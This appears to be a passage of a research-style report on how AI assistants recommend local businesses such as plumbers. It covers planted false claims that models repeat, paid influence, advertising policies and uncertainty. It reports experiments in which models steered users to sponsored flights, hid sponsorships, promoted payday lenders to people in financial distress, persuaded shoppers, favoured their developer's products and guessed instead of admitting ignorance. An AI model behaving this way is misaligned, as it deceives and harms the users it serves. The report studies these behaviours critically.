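That figure means less than it seems to. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out that it is a relative gain, measured in a simulator that had already given the model five documents, so the model was certain to receive the rewritten page. According to *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), the benchmark measured visibility by how many words of the answer drew on a source and how early they appeared. A page whose score rose from 20% to 28% would have gained 40%, even if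 the answer quoted it only to warn people away. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, publishing rewritten product pages on the open web and checking how ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok rank the products.

False claims on a page can get a brand recommended once the page reaches the model. When Chu and Hou added invented clinical evidence to an unknown skincare brand's description, the brand beat an established competitor 73% of the time, up from about 4%. The claims helped as much as 0.17 extra stars would have. More extravagant claims raised the success rate further on GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 55% to 9% on Claude.

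The benefit disappeared as competitors copied the tactic. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the models again chose the real brand 94% of the time. But an invented brand that made no claims while others did was never chosen in 1,414 trials. An honest plumber could face the same pressure to exaggerate, even though no one would gain from it in the long run.

In the best-known demonstration on the live web, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article that declared him the top hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited an invented championship. He published it on his own website in February 2026. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim and only Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot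 dog eating glory* treats the episode as evidence of a serious flaw. Gizmodo later found that Google and ChatGPT had stopped repeating the claim.

Germain chose a subject nobody else had written about, so no other page could contradict his. Results for "best plumber in Chicago" are harder to manipulate because thousands of pages compete for that search. A search for oil boiler repair in a small village is much more like the hot-dog case, and journalists probably wouldn't expose a false page about it.

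### Treating self-description as a claim

An assistant can guard against misleading claims by keeping track of who makes them. The phrase "the city's most trusted plumber" on a plumber's own website isn't evidence that people trust the plumber, but it would be if someone independent had said it.

Suppose 90% of good plumbers and 85% of bad ones call themselves reliable. If a plumber had an even chance of being good, reading that claim raises the chance to 51.4%. A licence number is better evidence because the assistant can look it up, and so is a fixed call-out fee, because customers will soon complain if it is false. The assistant should therefore use a firm's website to learn what it offers, check the claims that a register or other source can confirm, and give the firm's praise of itself almost no weight. If the assistant repeats that praise, it should attribute it ("the firm describes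 itself as...").

This rule would have stopped the hot-dog claim, whose only source was the supposed champion. It is weaker when a business pays someone else to publish praise for it, because the page then looks independent. A claim about a clinical trial also needs more than attribution. The assistant should look for the trial and ignore the claim if it can't find it.

Pitenin found that a website nearly doubled a Bali venue's odds of being named. This could have three explanations. The website may help the search find the venue, it may supply facts such as the menu, or the model may treat its advertising as evidence of quality. Discounting praise addresses only the last of these. It will put cafés with and without websites on a more equal footing if advertising explains most of the effect, but it will change almost nothing if search does, because the café without a website will still be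 missing from the candidate set.

A conjoint experiment could separate the second and third explanations. Researchers could show models the same café with no website text, with plain facts, or with the facts plus praise, and vary whether the praise comes from the owner or an independent reviewer. If the owner's praise raises the café's chance of selection, the model gives too much weight to what businesses say about themselves. If only the facts raise it, the model is probably using the website well. Testing the first explanation would require live searches, with and without each café's website in the results.

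An assistant should not discount everything a business publishes about itself. A new plumber's website may be the only place that lists the areas served, the prices and the emergency number. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes judging such text by whether it is truthful, keeps its original meaning, is open about its purpose and contains no hidden instructions, even if its author wrote it to be found. For example, a plumber might add "we repair oil boilers, Sundays included" to attract AI assistants, and customers would find that information useful too.

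## Paid influence: published rules and experiments on models and people

A business that can't attract an assistant with better web pages may be able to pay for a recommendation instead. Paid influence is any payment or commercial interest that could change which business the assistant names or how it describes it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence by comparing what a system does with and without the commercial arrangement. In simplified form,

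influence = P(business named, with the arrangement) − P(business named, without it)

where the user and the request are the same in both cases. If an assistant would name a plumber in 20% of its answers without a deal and names it in 35% with one, the deal's influence is 15 percentage points. A user sees only one answer, and can't tell from it whether the plumber would have appeared anyway.

### How money can reach an answer

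| Route | How it could affect someone looking for a plumber |
|---|---|
| Labelled ads beside the answer | A plumber pays to appear below the three recommended firms |
| Commissions | The assistant's company earns a fee when the user books one of the firms |
| A deploying company's instructions | A home-repair site builds an assistant on another company's model and tells it to favour partner firms |
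| Data partnerships | The assistant takes its reviews from one directory, so plumbers missing from that directory rarely appear |
| The developer's own products | The assistant sends the user to its developer's booking service, which lists only some plumbers |

Ads are the easiest form of paid influence to recognise, because the user can see where the answer ends and the ad begins. Commissions may leave no trace in the answer. Qiu and Mei describe features from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity that let people buy products through an assistant. If people could book local services the same way, commissions would give the assistant's company a reason to care which plumber the user picks. Suppose every participating plumber pays the same $20 per booking. The company then has no reason to prefer one participant to another, but it has a reason to leave out a better plumber who doesn't take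 part.

A data partnership can favour some businesses without anyone paying for a recommendation. Yelp, for example, licenses its reviews to OpenAI. If a directory also sells prominent positions, an assistant that copies the directory's order will favour the businesses that paid for them. It is safer for the assistant to take only the reviews and rank the businesses itself.

### What the companies promise

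OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for logged-in US adults on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* ("Testing ads in ChatGPT", 2026) states that ads do not influence answers and that every ad is labeled and visually separate from the answer. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Advertisers get only totals, such as the number of clicks.

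Ads are not allowed near sensitive or regulated topics such as health. A plumber could advertise beside an answer about a leaking pipe, but a clinic's ad should not appear beside an answer about knee pain. In May, OpenAI announced plans to extend the test to the United Kingdom, Japan and three other countries. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) reports an asking price of $60 per 1,000 views.

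Qiu and Mei compared the official positions of the main assistants as of May 2026.

| Assistant | Published position |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers for some Free and Go users, with no influence on answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
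| Meta AI | Shopping help, and use of conversations to choose ads on Meta's other services; no disclosed paid placement in answers |
| Perplexity | An algorithm ranks product listings, and advertisers cannot pay to appear in related products |
| Claude | No ads, no advertiser influence on answers and no unrequested product placements |

Researchers found no public documentation of a company selling places inside the text a model writes, but the research literature already includes auction designs for this, some of which let advertisers bid to influence the answer word by word.

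OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or upgrades for OpenAI or any other developer of large language models (section "No other objectives"). Neither users nor companies that build on the model can override this. In the section's example, a user on the free plan is short of money and wants quick coding hints and help with emails. The assistant should compare the plans and explain that the free one may be enough, rather than urge the user to upgrade.

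That text dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce a newer version from August 18, 2026. The changes listed there don't concern this section, but the notes also mention a few small edits without describing them.

The rule covers revenue for the model's developer but not for a shop or booking site that uses the model. In another example from the Model Spec, the store Acme tells its assistant not to bring up competitors and to steer customers towards Acme's own products, and the assistant is supposed to comply. A home-repair site could likewise tell an OpenAI model to favour partner plumbers without breaking this particular rule.

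### Which promises outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether ads are labeled and appear outside the answer. Researchers can subscribe to a paid plan to check that it has no ads, or ask hundreds of health questions and record any ads that appear. These promises concern what is on the screen, so a company that broke one would probably get caught.

It is much harder to check that ads don't influence answers. A model could favour advertisers because of its training or hidden instructions, and outsiders can see neither. They could compare a free account that shows ads with a paid account that doesn't, but the two may use different models, so a difference in the answers wouldn't show that the ads caused it. Perplexity's promise about product listings is also hard to check, since only the company can see its contracts and ranking code. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its released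 models don't yet fully follow it.

Anthropic's promise not to show ads is easy to check, and a company that sells no ads has less reason to favour advertisers. But the promise covers only conversations in Claude itself, so another company can still build a booking assistant on a Claude model and give it commercial instructions.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes that regulators require regular independent audits and a separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that train the model's behaviour. It also suggests an outright ban on paid influence over answers. Auditors with access to instructions and training records could check promises that outsiders can't.

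### The law on undisclosed paid ranking

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these can include rankings that look objective but depend on undisclosed payments, and cites the FTC's 2020 complaint against the comparison site LendEDU. An assistant's list of three plumbers looks objective too, so a company that secretly sold places on it would probably face the same charge. The FTC has also warned companies about hidden fees and misleading price comparisons.

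The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is more specific. It bans traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads and payments for a higher rank. It treats services as products and defines ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses. These definitions seem broad enough to cover an assistant's list of plumbers. However, the ban applies to results for an "online search query", and a company could argue that a conversation with an assistant isn't one.

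Unlike the bans on fake reviews, these rules can apply even when everything the assistant says about a business is true. They require disclosure but don't prohibit paid ranking, so a company can sell places on a list if it tells users clearly enough.

### Experiments with sponsored flights

Wu and colleagues tested what models do when a deploying company asks them to favour its sponsors. They had 23 models act as the assistant on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions named the airlines that paid it commission and suggested that the assistant give them priority. A user asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one at little more than half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial, so bias towards particular airlines can't explain the results.

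Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows results for five of the newer models and from two further experiments.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Raised a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% | 60% or more |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% | 60% or more |
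| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

The disclosure figures come from an experiment in which the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least sometimes, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. Across all models, these replies failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time and left out the price 21% of the time. The disclosure rate depends heavily on which model classifies the replies. Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of the five to choose the sponsored flight in the first experiment but the most likely to hide a sponsorship in this one, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on another.

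Wu and colleagues found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in these replies, so checking facts alone would have missed the bias, which was in the emphasis. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so honest descriptions should favour the sponsored flight at most half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast favoured it in 95% of the replies that mentioned it, while Claude 4.5 Opus never favoured it.

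Some of the flight recommendations can reasonably be defended as following the site's instructions, but the payday loan recommendations can't. In the loan experiment, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the instructions told the model to promote payday lenders only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Payday loans are very expensive short-term loans that can trap people in debt. Nine of the ten models tested still promoted the lenders at least 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so the behaviour is avoidable even under commercial instructions.

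These experiments don't show that any booking site gives such instructions. The models tested are also about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. A user can compare air fares on another site in a minute, but someone who gets a sponsored plumber has no similar way to find out how much worse off the sponsorship left them, because plumbers differ in quality as well as price and nobody has a record of either.

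### Why the user's wealth mattered

Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose details suggested that they were well off and to 48.6% of users who seemed disadvantaged. To separate concern for the user from concern for the company, Wu and colleagues fitted the model

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β(c₀ − c₁)/w + γrc₁)

c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₀ is the price of the cheaper one, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. The constant α measures a general tendency to recommend sponsors, β is the weight on the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and γ is the weight on the site's commission. An extra $800 is 160% of the wealth of someone who has $500 but 0.4% of the wealth of someone who has $200,000.

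Most models responded to the user's wealth but responded less consistently to the commission. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found the same pattern. The table shows how often that model recommended the sponsored flight.

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
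| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

Changing the commission moved the rate by at most six points, while going from the poorest user to the richest moved it by almost 80. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old model, but the result suggests that limiting commissions might do little good, because even a 1% commission was enough to influence its recommendations. It also shows that the model didn't treat unnecessary spending as a loss if the user could afford it, even though a well-off person gets nothing for the extra $800 either.

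If models choose plumbers the same way, a user who mentions a large house may get the sponsored firm more often. A user's apparent wealth doesn't justify recommending a firm that offers worse value.

Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended fewer sponsored flights, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended more, often over 90%. A company that adds such an instruction should therefore test whether it works, though removing the request to favour sponsors is more reliable.

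### Asking for a neutral table

Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, then tested whether users could protect themselves by adding one of four short requests to their message. The table gives the share of sponsored recommendations.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
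| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The most successful request combined a table with an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, although the paper's title credits the table. In the open-weight models, that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. Maier and colleagues didn't test a table alone, so its separate effect is unknown. Asking the assistant to play an independent adviser was the least effective request, possibly because some models treated this as role-play and still followed the site's instructions.

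The same request is harder to write for a plumber, because "the cheapest acceptable one" assumes the user knows which plumbers are acceptable. The user can still ask for a table with each firm's licence, rating, number of reviews and call-out fee, and say which matters most. The table makes it harder for the assistant to hide a high price behind a friendly description. It doesn't help if the commercial arrangement has already kept the best firms out of the candidate set, since every row could then be a sponsor.

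Maier and colleagues argue that teaching people to make such requests is the strongest remedy they measured. They also expect comparison sites to limit sponsors' prices, as those sites did for air fares. Both remedies seem weaker for local services, because most people won't know the right wording, plumbers often don't publish prices, and a comparison site can have the same conflict of interest, as LendEDU did.

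Neither remedy helps someone in financial distress. In the repeated payday-loan experiment, both OpenAI models promoted payday lending in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts include any reply with a phrase such as "payday loan", even as a warning, so the true rates may be lower. Maier and colleagues conclude that only better safety training can protect these users, but a company deploying a model could also refuse payday lenders as sponsors.

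### Biased questions and self-promotion

A company can also influence a recommendation through the questions its assistant asks. Suppose a sponsored plumber is available tonight and a rival charges half as much. If the assistant asks only how soon the user needs someone, the answer will favour the sponsor, even though the user might care more about price.

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested whether the question an assistant asks can steer a recommendation toward a sponsored product. Simulated shoppers each chose between two products. One model asked a question about the shopper's preferences, and another made the recommendation without knowing which product was sponsored. When the question was neutral, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. Telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale did not change that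 share. When Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the share rose to 70%.

A model judged a sample of 20 of these conversations and found every final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. The problem was in the question the shopper was answering. The test was small, with invented shoppers and very similar products, and the harmful version needed an explicit instruction. It shows that this kind of influence is possible, but not whether companies use it. An assistant can avoid the problem by first asking an open question, such as "What matters most to you?"

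A model may also favor its developer's products without being instructed to. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics. The models placed their own developer's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores would justify, equivalent to moving up one place in every fifth ranking. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models.

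This average effect is small, and it doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models to sell, which the Model Spec forbids. A model may have learned more about its own developer's products, and benchmarks are an imperfect measure of which product suits a user. No AI developer competes with local plumbers, but some run maps, shopping or checkout services. The study is a reason to test whether their assistants favour businesses that use those services, but it gives no evidence that they do.

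### What persuasion did to shoppers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow a biased recommendation, which the experiments on models don't show. The participants were 2,012 US readers of e-books, who each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so about 20% of people would pick a sponsored one by chance. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models.

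The detection score in the table is the average share of correct answers when people named the products they thought the system had promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Listed first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
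| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format alone made little difference. Many more people chose sponsored books when Salvi and colleagues told the model to persuade, and the increase was similar for all five models. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but it still led far more people to sponsored books than placement alone did.

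Labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about one. Even with a 12-point reduction, nearly half of people would still have chosen a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it with how the chatbot was arguing.

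The chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others and used more enthusiastic language. They also attached warnings to the other books or described them flatly, and these two habits were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The researchers didn't assign the habits at random, so the habits may not have caused the choices. Still, an assistant could easily favour one plumber in the same way, by giving one firm three lively sentences and another only the words "also available". Using the same fields and similar lengths for every firm would make this harder.

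How much the persuasion harmed anyone is less clear. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept it about as often as the others. The share who kept their book was about five percentage points lower after they learned which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had genuinely convinced participants. But the catalogue came from lists of readers' favourite books and the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others. If bad plumbers were more willing to pay for recommendations than good ones, the same persuasion would do much more damage, and customers who couldn't judge the repair might be just as satisfied.

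The experiment may also overstate the effect for local services. Most participants preferred $1 to their book, so many probably didn't care much which book they chose. Salvi and colleagues had also asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. Someone about to spend $2,000 on pipework has more reason to check, though a person with a leaking ceiling may call the first firm the assistant praises.

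The results are fairly reassuring about ads that stay outside the answer, since placement alone had little effect. They are less reassuring about OpenAI's plans. Tubefilter quotes OpenAI's Fidji Simo as saying that people may soon be able to ask an ad questions before they buy. Such an ad could be labeled and leave the main answer unchanged, yet still involve the kind of sales conversation that worked so well in this experiment.

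### What a company owes the user

Some scholars argue that companies should owe their assistants' users a fiduciary duty, as lawyers do their clients. This is a duty to act in the best interests of someone who depends on your judgement. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that companies take on this duty when they design an assistant to behave like a trusted adviser. If a company had taken money from payday lenders, for example, its assistant would have to disclose this when someone asked about business loans. If the conflict were serious enough, the company would have to remove it or have the assistant decline to answer.

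Erickson responds to the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty by arguing that the duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant, and that an assistant, unlike a hammer, gives personal advice. Erickson also rejects the objection that such a duty is impractical, because law firms and medical practices already manage it. Another objection is that a loyal assistant would overrule its users for their own good, but a human adviser can warn a client about a risk and still respect the client's decision.

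Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, defines more exactly when the duty arises. The company must control something important to the user's welfare, the user must be unable to check how it uses that control, and the user must have come to rely on it. The company must also have undertaken to act for the user, either in a contract or through the assistant's design. Lange argues that a general-purpose assistant meets the conditions if someone uses it for months and trusts it with personal information. A chatbot that someone uses once to book a plumber probably doesn't.

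On this account, a company can breach its duty without harming anyone. If it secretly took a fee to recommend a plumber who turned out to be excellent, it would still have been disloyal. This helps when there is no ground truth, because someone can prove a breach by showing that the company let the payment affect its choice, without proving that another plumber would have been better.

A fiduciary duty would be expensive for companies that rely on advertising. OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access, which matters to people who can't afford a subscription. But a company can sell labelled ads beside an answer without selling the answer, so this argument supports advertising more than paid recommendations. A stronger objection is that the duty would be hard to enforce. Clients can sue a disloyal lawyer, but a user who doesn't know about a payment has no reason to sue, so enforcement would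 need auditors or regulators who can see the company's contracts and instructions.

Disclosure alone is a simpler rule. It fits existing law, lets the user decide and is easy to check. But Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that it offers weak protection when the assistant is arguing for a sponsor. A more explicit notice, such as "this firm pays us to recommend it", might work better than the word "Sponsored", but their experiment didn't test one. Wu and colleagues' results also show that companies can't rely on models to disclose sponsorships, so the app should add the notice automatically.

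Disclosure works best when the user already knows whose assistant it is. Someone who opens a chat on a plumbing franchise's website expects to hear about that franchise's plumbers, and the franchise has no duty to advertise its competitors. Its assistant should still give true prices, admit when the franchise doesn't do the work the user needs, and say that it can book only the franchise's own plumbers.

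The right to promote one's own goods is a weaker defence for a site that seems to compare the whole market, like the flight-booking site in the experiments, and weaker still for a general assistant. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Gemini for the best plumber nearby expects the assistant to choose on their behalf. A franchise that wants to pay to appear can buy a labelled ad below the answer, where it doesn't displace a better plumber.

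## How an assistant should express uncertainty about a recommendation

An assistant that takes no money for its recommendations can still mislead people by sounding surer than its evidence allows. When it recommends a plumber, it can be uncertain about the facts, the quality of the work and what the user wants. It should word each kind of uncertainty differently, because the user can do something different about each.

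| What is uncertain | Example | What reduces the uncertainty | Useful wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the facts are right | Is the firm licensed, and does it work on Sundays? | Looking it up | "The state register shows an active licence today" |
| Whether the business is good | Will the repair last, and is the price fair? | Better evidence, though never completely | "Customers rate it 4.7, but few could judge the repair itself" |
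| What the user wants | Someone tonight, or the lowest price this week? | Asking the user | "I've assumed you need someone today" |

A general disclaimer such as "I may be wrong, so please verify" does not distinguish between the three kinds of uncertainty. A user who reads it might check the opening hours, find them correct and conclude that the plumber is good. "The right plumber depends on your needs" is true but has a similar fault, because knowing the user's needs does not show whether the plumber's phone number works.

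Precise facts can make a weak judgement sound well founded. An assistant that has confirmed a plumber's address, licence and hours still knows little about the plumber's work, so it should state what it confirmed separately from how much it knows about quality.

### When a question is worth asking

Asking the user settles only what the user wants, and every question delays the answer, even for people whose needs the assistant would have guessed correctly. Let p be the chance that a guess is wrong, w the time a wrong guess costs the user, and q the time it takes to answer the question. Asking saves time on average when

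p × w > q

An assistant that is unsure of a detail should usually state its assumption instead of asking, provided the user will notice a mistake. Suppose it has to guess the district of a user who needs a plumber. A question takes 15 seconds to answer, and a wrong guess leads to five minutes of calls to plumbers who don't work there, so asking saves time on average if the guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. But if the assistant states its guess ("these firms cover the north side"), a user who lives elsewhere might need only 20 seconds to correct it, and asking saves time only if that chance is above 75%. The assistant should still ask about a patient's insurance before recommending a doctor, because the patient may not notice until the bill arrives that it assumed the doctor accepts their plan.

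OpenAI gives its models similar advice in the Model Spec, but without a formula. If someone asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another one. If someone asks who plays for "the Giants", it should ask which of three teams they mean, unless it already knows which one they follow. Where possible, it should ask and start work at the same time. For the leaking pipe, it would give three names and ask its question in the same reply.

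An assistant doesn't need to ask a question if one sentence can cover both answers. For example, "If you rent, call your landlord first" helps tenants and takes homeowners only a second to read. A question is also pointless if no answer would change the list, such as a question about budget when none of the local plumbers publishes prices.

### How well models know what they don't know

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the phone numbers it gives with 90% confidence should work. But a calibrated model may still not help users decide which numbers to check. If 70% of the numbers work, a model that states 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated.

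Researchers can check whether an assistant's confidence in the phone numbers it gives matches its accuracy, but they can't do this for its claim that a plumber is the best in town, because that claim has no ground truth. If an assistant calls a plumber "a 92% match", nobody can show that the figure is wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki cite earlier research in which models' expressed confidence poorly predicted their accuracy even on checkable facts.

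It is easier to measure whether models admit that they don't know something. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance when it can't answer a question correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

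A rate of 50% means that a model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers were wrong. Based on its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Claude Opus 5.5 answered about 65% of the questions correctly and half of the rest wrongly, so about one in five of its answers was wrong. For Gemini 4 Argon, which answered 48% of the questions correctly, about one in 24 answers was wrong.

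A low rate of guessing doesn't guarantee trustworthy answers either. In its original results, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that GPT-5 guessed on 81% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But GPT-5 got 39% of all the questions right and Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16%, so, ignoring partly correct answers, 56% of the answers GPT-5 gave were wrong, compared with 58% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

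Developers can reduce guessing quickly. The guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It can also rise again. On the revised test, the rate was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Models may guess partly because of how developers and others grade them. A test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for attempting every question (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Users may create a similar incentive, because an invented doctor looks more helpful than "I don't know" to someone who hasn't checked whether the doctor exists.

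These rates may not carry over to local businesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current test has 3,000 questions and gives models no tools, so it is weak evidence about search-backed answers. Its questions also have correct answers. A model that recognises when it doesn't know a date may still answer "name three good plumbers", because a request for suggestions doesn't seem to have a wrong answer. Ibrahim and Zaki's audit supports this worry, because the open-weight model's refusals depended far more on the wording of the request than on whether the model knew any real doctors.

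If the rates did carry over, they would matter more for local businesses than for general knowledge, because models can correctly answer far fewer questions about local businesses from memory. Suppose two models can each give a correct name from memory for 10% of requests. On the remaining requests, the first model guesses 50% of the time and the second guesses 4% of the time. Then 82% of the names the first model gives would be wrong, compared with 26% of the second's.

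### How people react to hedged answers

Admitting uncertainty is useful only if people act on it. In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

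This suggests that an assistant should say "I couldn't confirm the licence" instead of "licensing information may vary". But the medical questions had right answers, and the participants could use their own knowledge to judge a doubtful reply. Someone who knows no plumbers can't do that, so a hedge may only make them anxious unless the assistant also gives them something to check. Hedging every recommendation equally wouldn't help, because the user would have no reason to doubt one name more than another.

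Many people already seem to trust AI recommendations. In BrightLocal's 2026 survey of 1,002 people, 455 had used AI to find local businesses. Of these users, 63% trusted its recommendations and 10% distrusted them. Among non-users, 53% distrusted them. In the whole sample, 42% trusted AI as much as reviews, as did 64% of the AI users, which implies that about a quarter of non-users did too. Someone who distrusts both equally would give the same answer, so it doesn't necessarily show trust in AI.

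Of the AI users, 88% said they check whether a review is legitimate or where it came from, and 97% said they at least sometimes compare AI recommendations with real reviews, including 42% who said they always do. People often overstate how careful they are, and in Salvi and colleagues' experiment with e-books, most shoppers didn't notice that a chatbot was promoting sponsored titles. BrightLocal also has a commercial interest in businesses believing that customers still read reviews.

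An assistant that says where its information came from helps users check its recommendation against a different source. Otherwise, even careful users may unknowingly check the same source the assistant used. If an assistant chose a plumber based on Google reviews, reading those reviews confirms only that the assistant reported them correctly. It won't reveal that a review is fake or that the plumber has no licence.

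### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The more uncertain the model is and the more harm a mistake could cause, the more explicit it should be. By this rule, an assistant doesn't need to mention a small doubt about a café's opening date, but it should mention that it couldn't find a surgeon's licence.

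OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking works well for a phone number but is hard to apply to "Plumber B is the best choice", which nobody can check. Another of OpenAI's instructions fits better. When someone asks for an opinion, the model should present its reply as subjective rather than uncertain. The wording should make it easy to tell an opinion, such as "I'd call B first", from a fact, such as "B has an active licence".

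By default, an assistant should express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date", and give percentages only if the user asks for them. It should also leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need. For example, if it has no source for "known for honest pricing", it should drop the phrase rather than add "reportedly".

An assistant can also hedge too much. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI rejects a reply that only says it's hard to know and prefers one that gives the reported reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them.

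Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude should acknowledge what it doesn't know and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate someone, and it does not consider an unhelpful answer automatically safe. If two plumbers are nearly tied, "their reviews are too close to separate them" is a clear statement about the evidence, whereas "they're both great in their own way" is vague.

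Neither document has detailed rules for recommending businesses, and both are evidence of the companies' aims, which may differ from what users get.

### Naming the source instead of a score

Ibrahim and Zaki propose that an assistant tell the user what kind of source supports each name, instead of giving a confidence score. Their reason is that recommendations differ in kind. A doctor's name from a register and one that the model made up don't lie at two points on a single scale of certainty, and a score would hide that. For local businesses, the labels could look like this:

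| Label | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Checked against the state licence register" | The firm holds a licence | How good and how expensive the work is |
| "From reviews only" | Customers' accounts of punctuality, manners and results | Whether the firm is licensed, and whether the work was necessary |
| "From the firm's own website" | What the firm says it offers | Whether it is true |
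| "From memory, unchecked" | Very little | Whether the firm exists |

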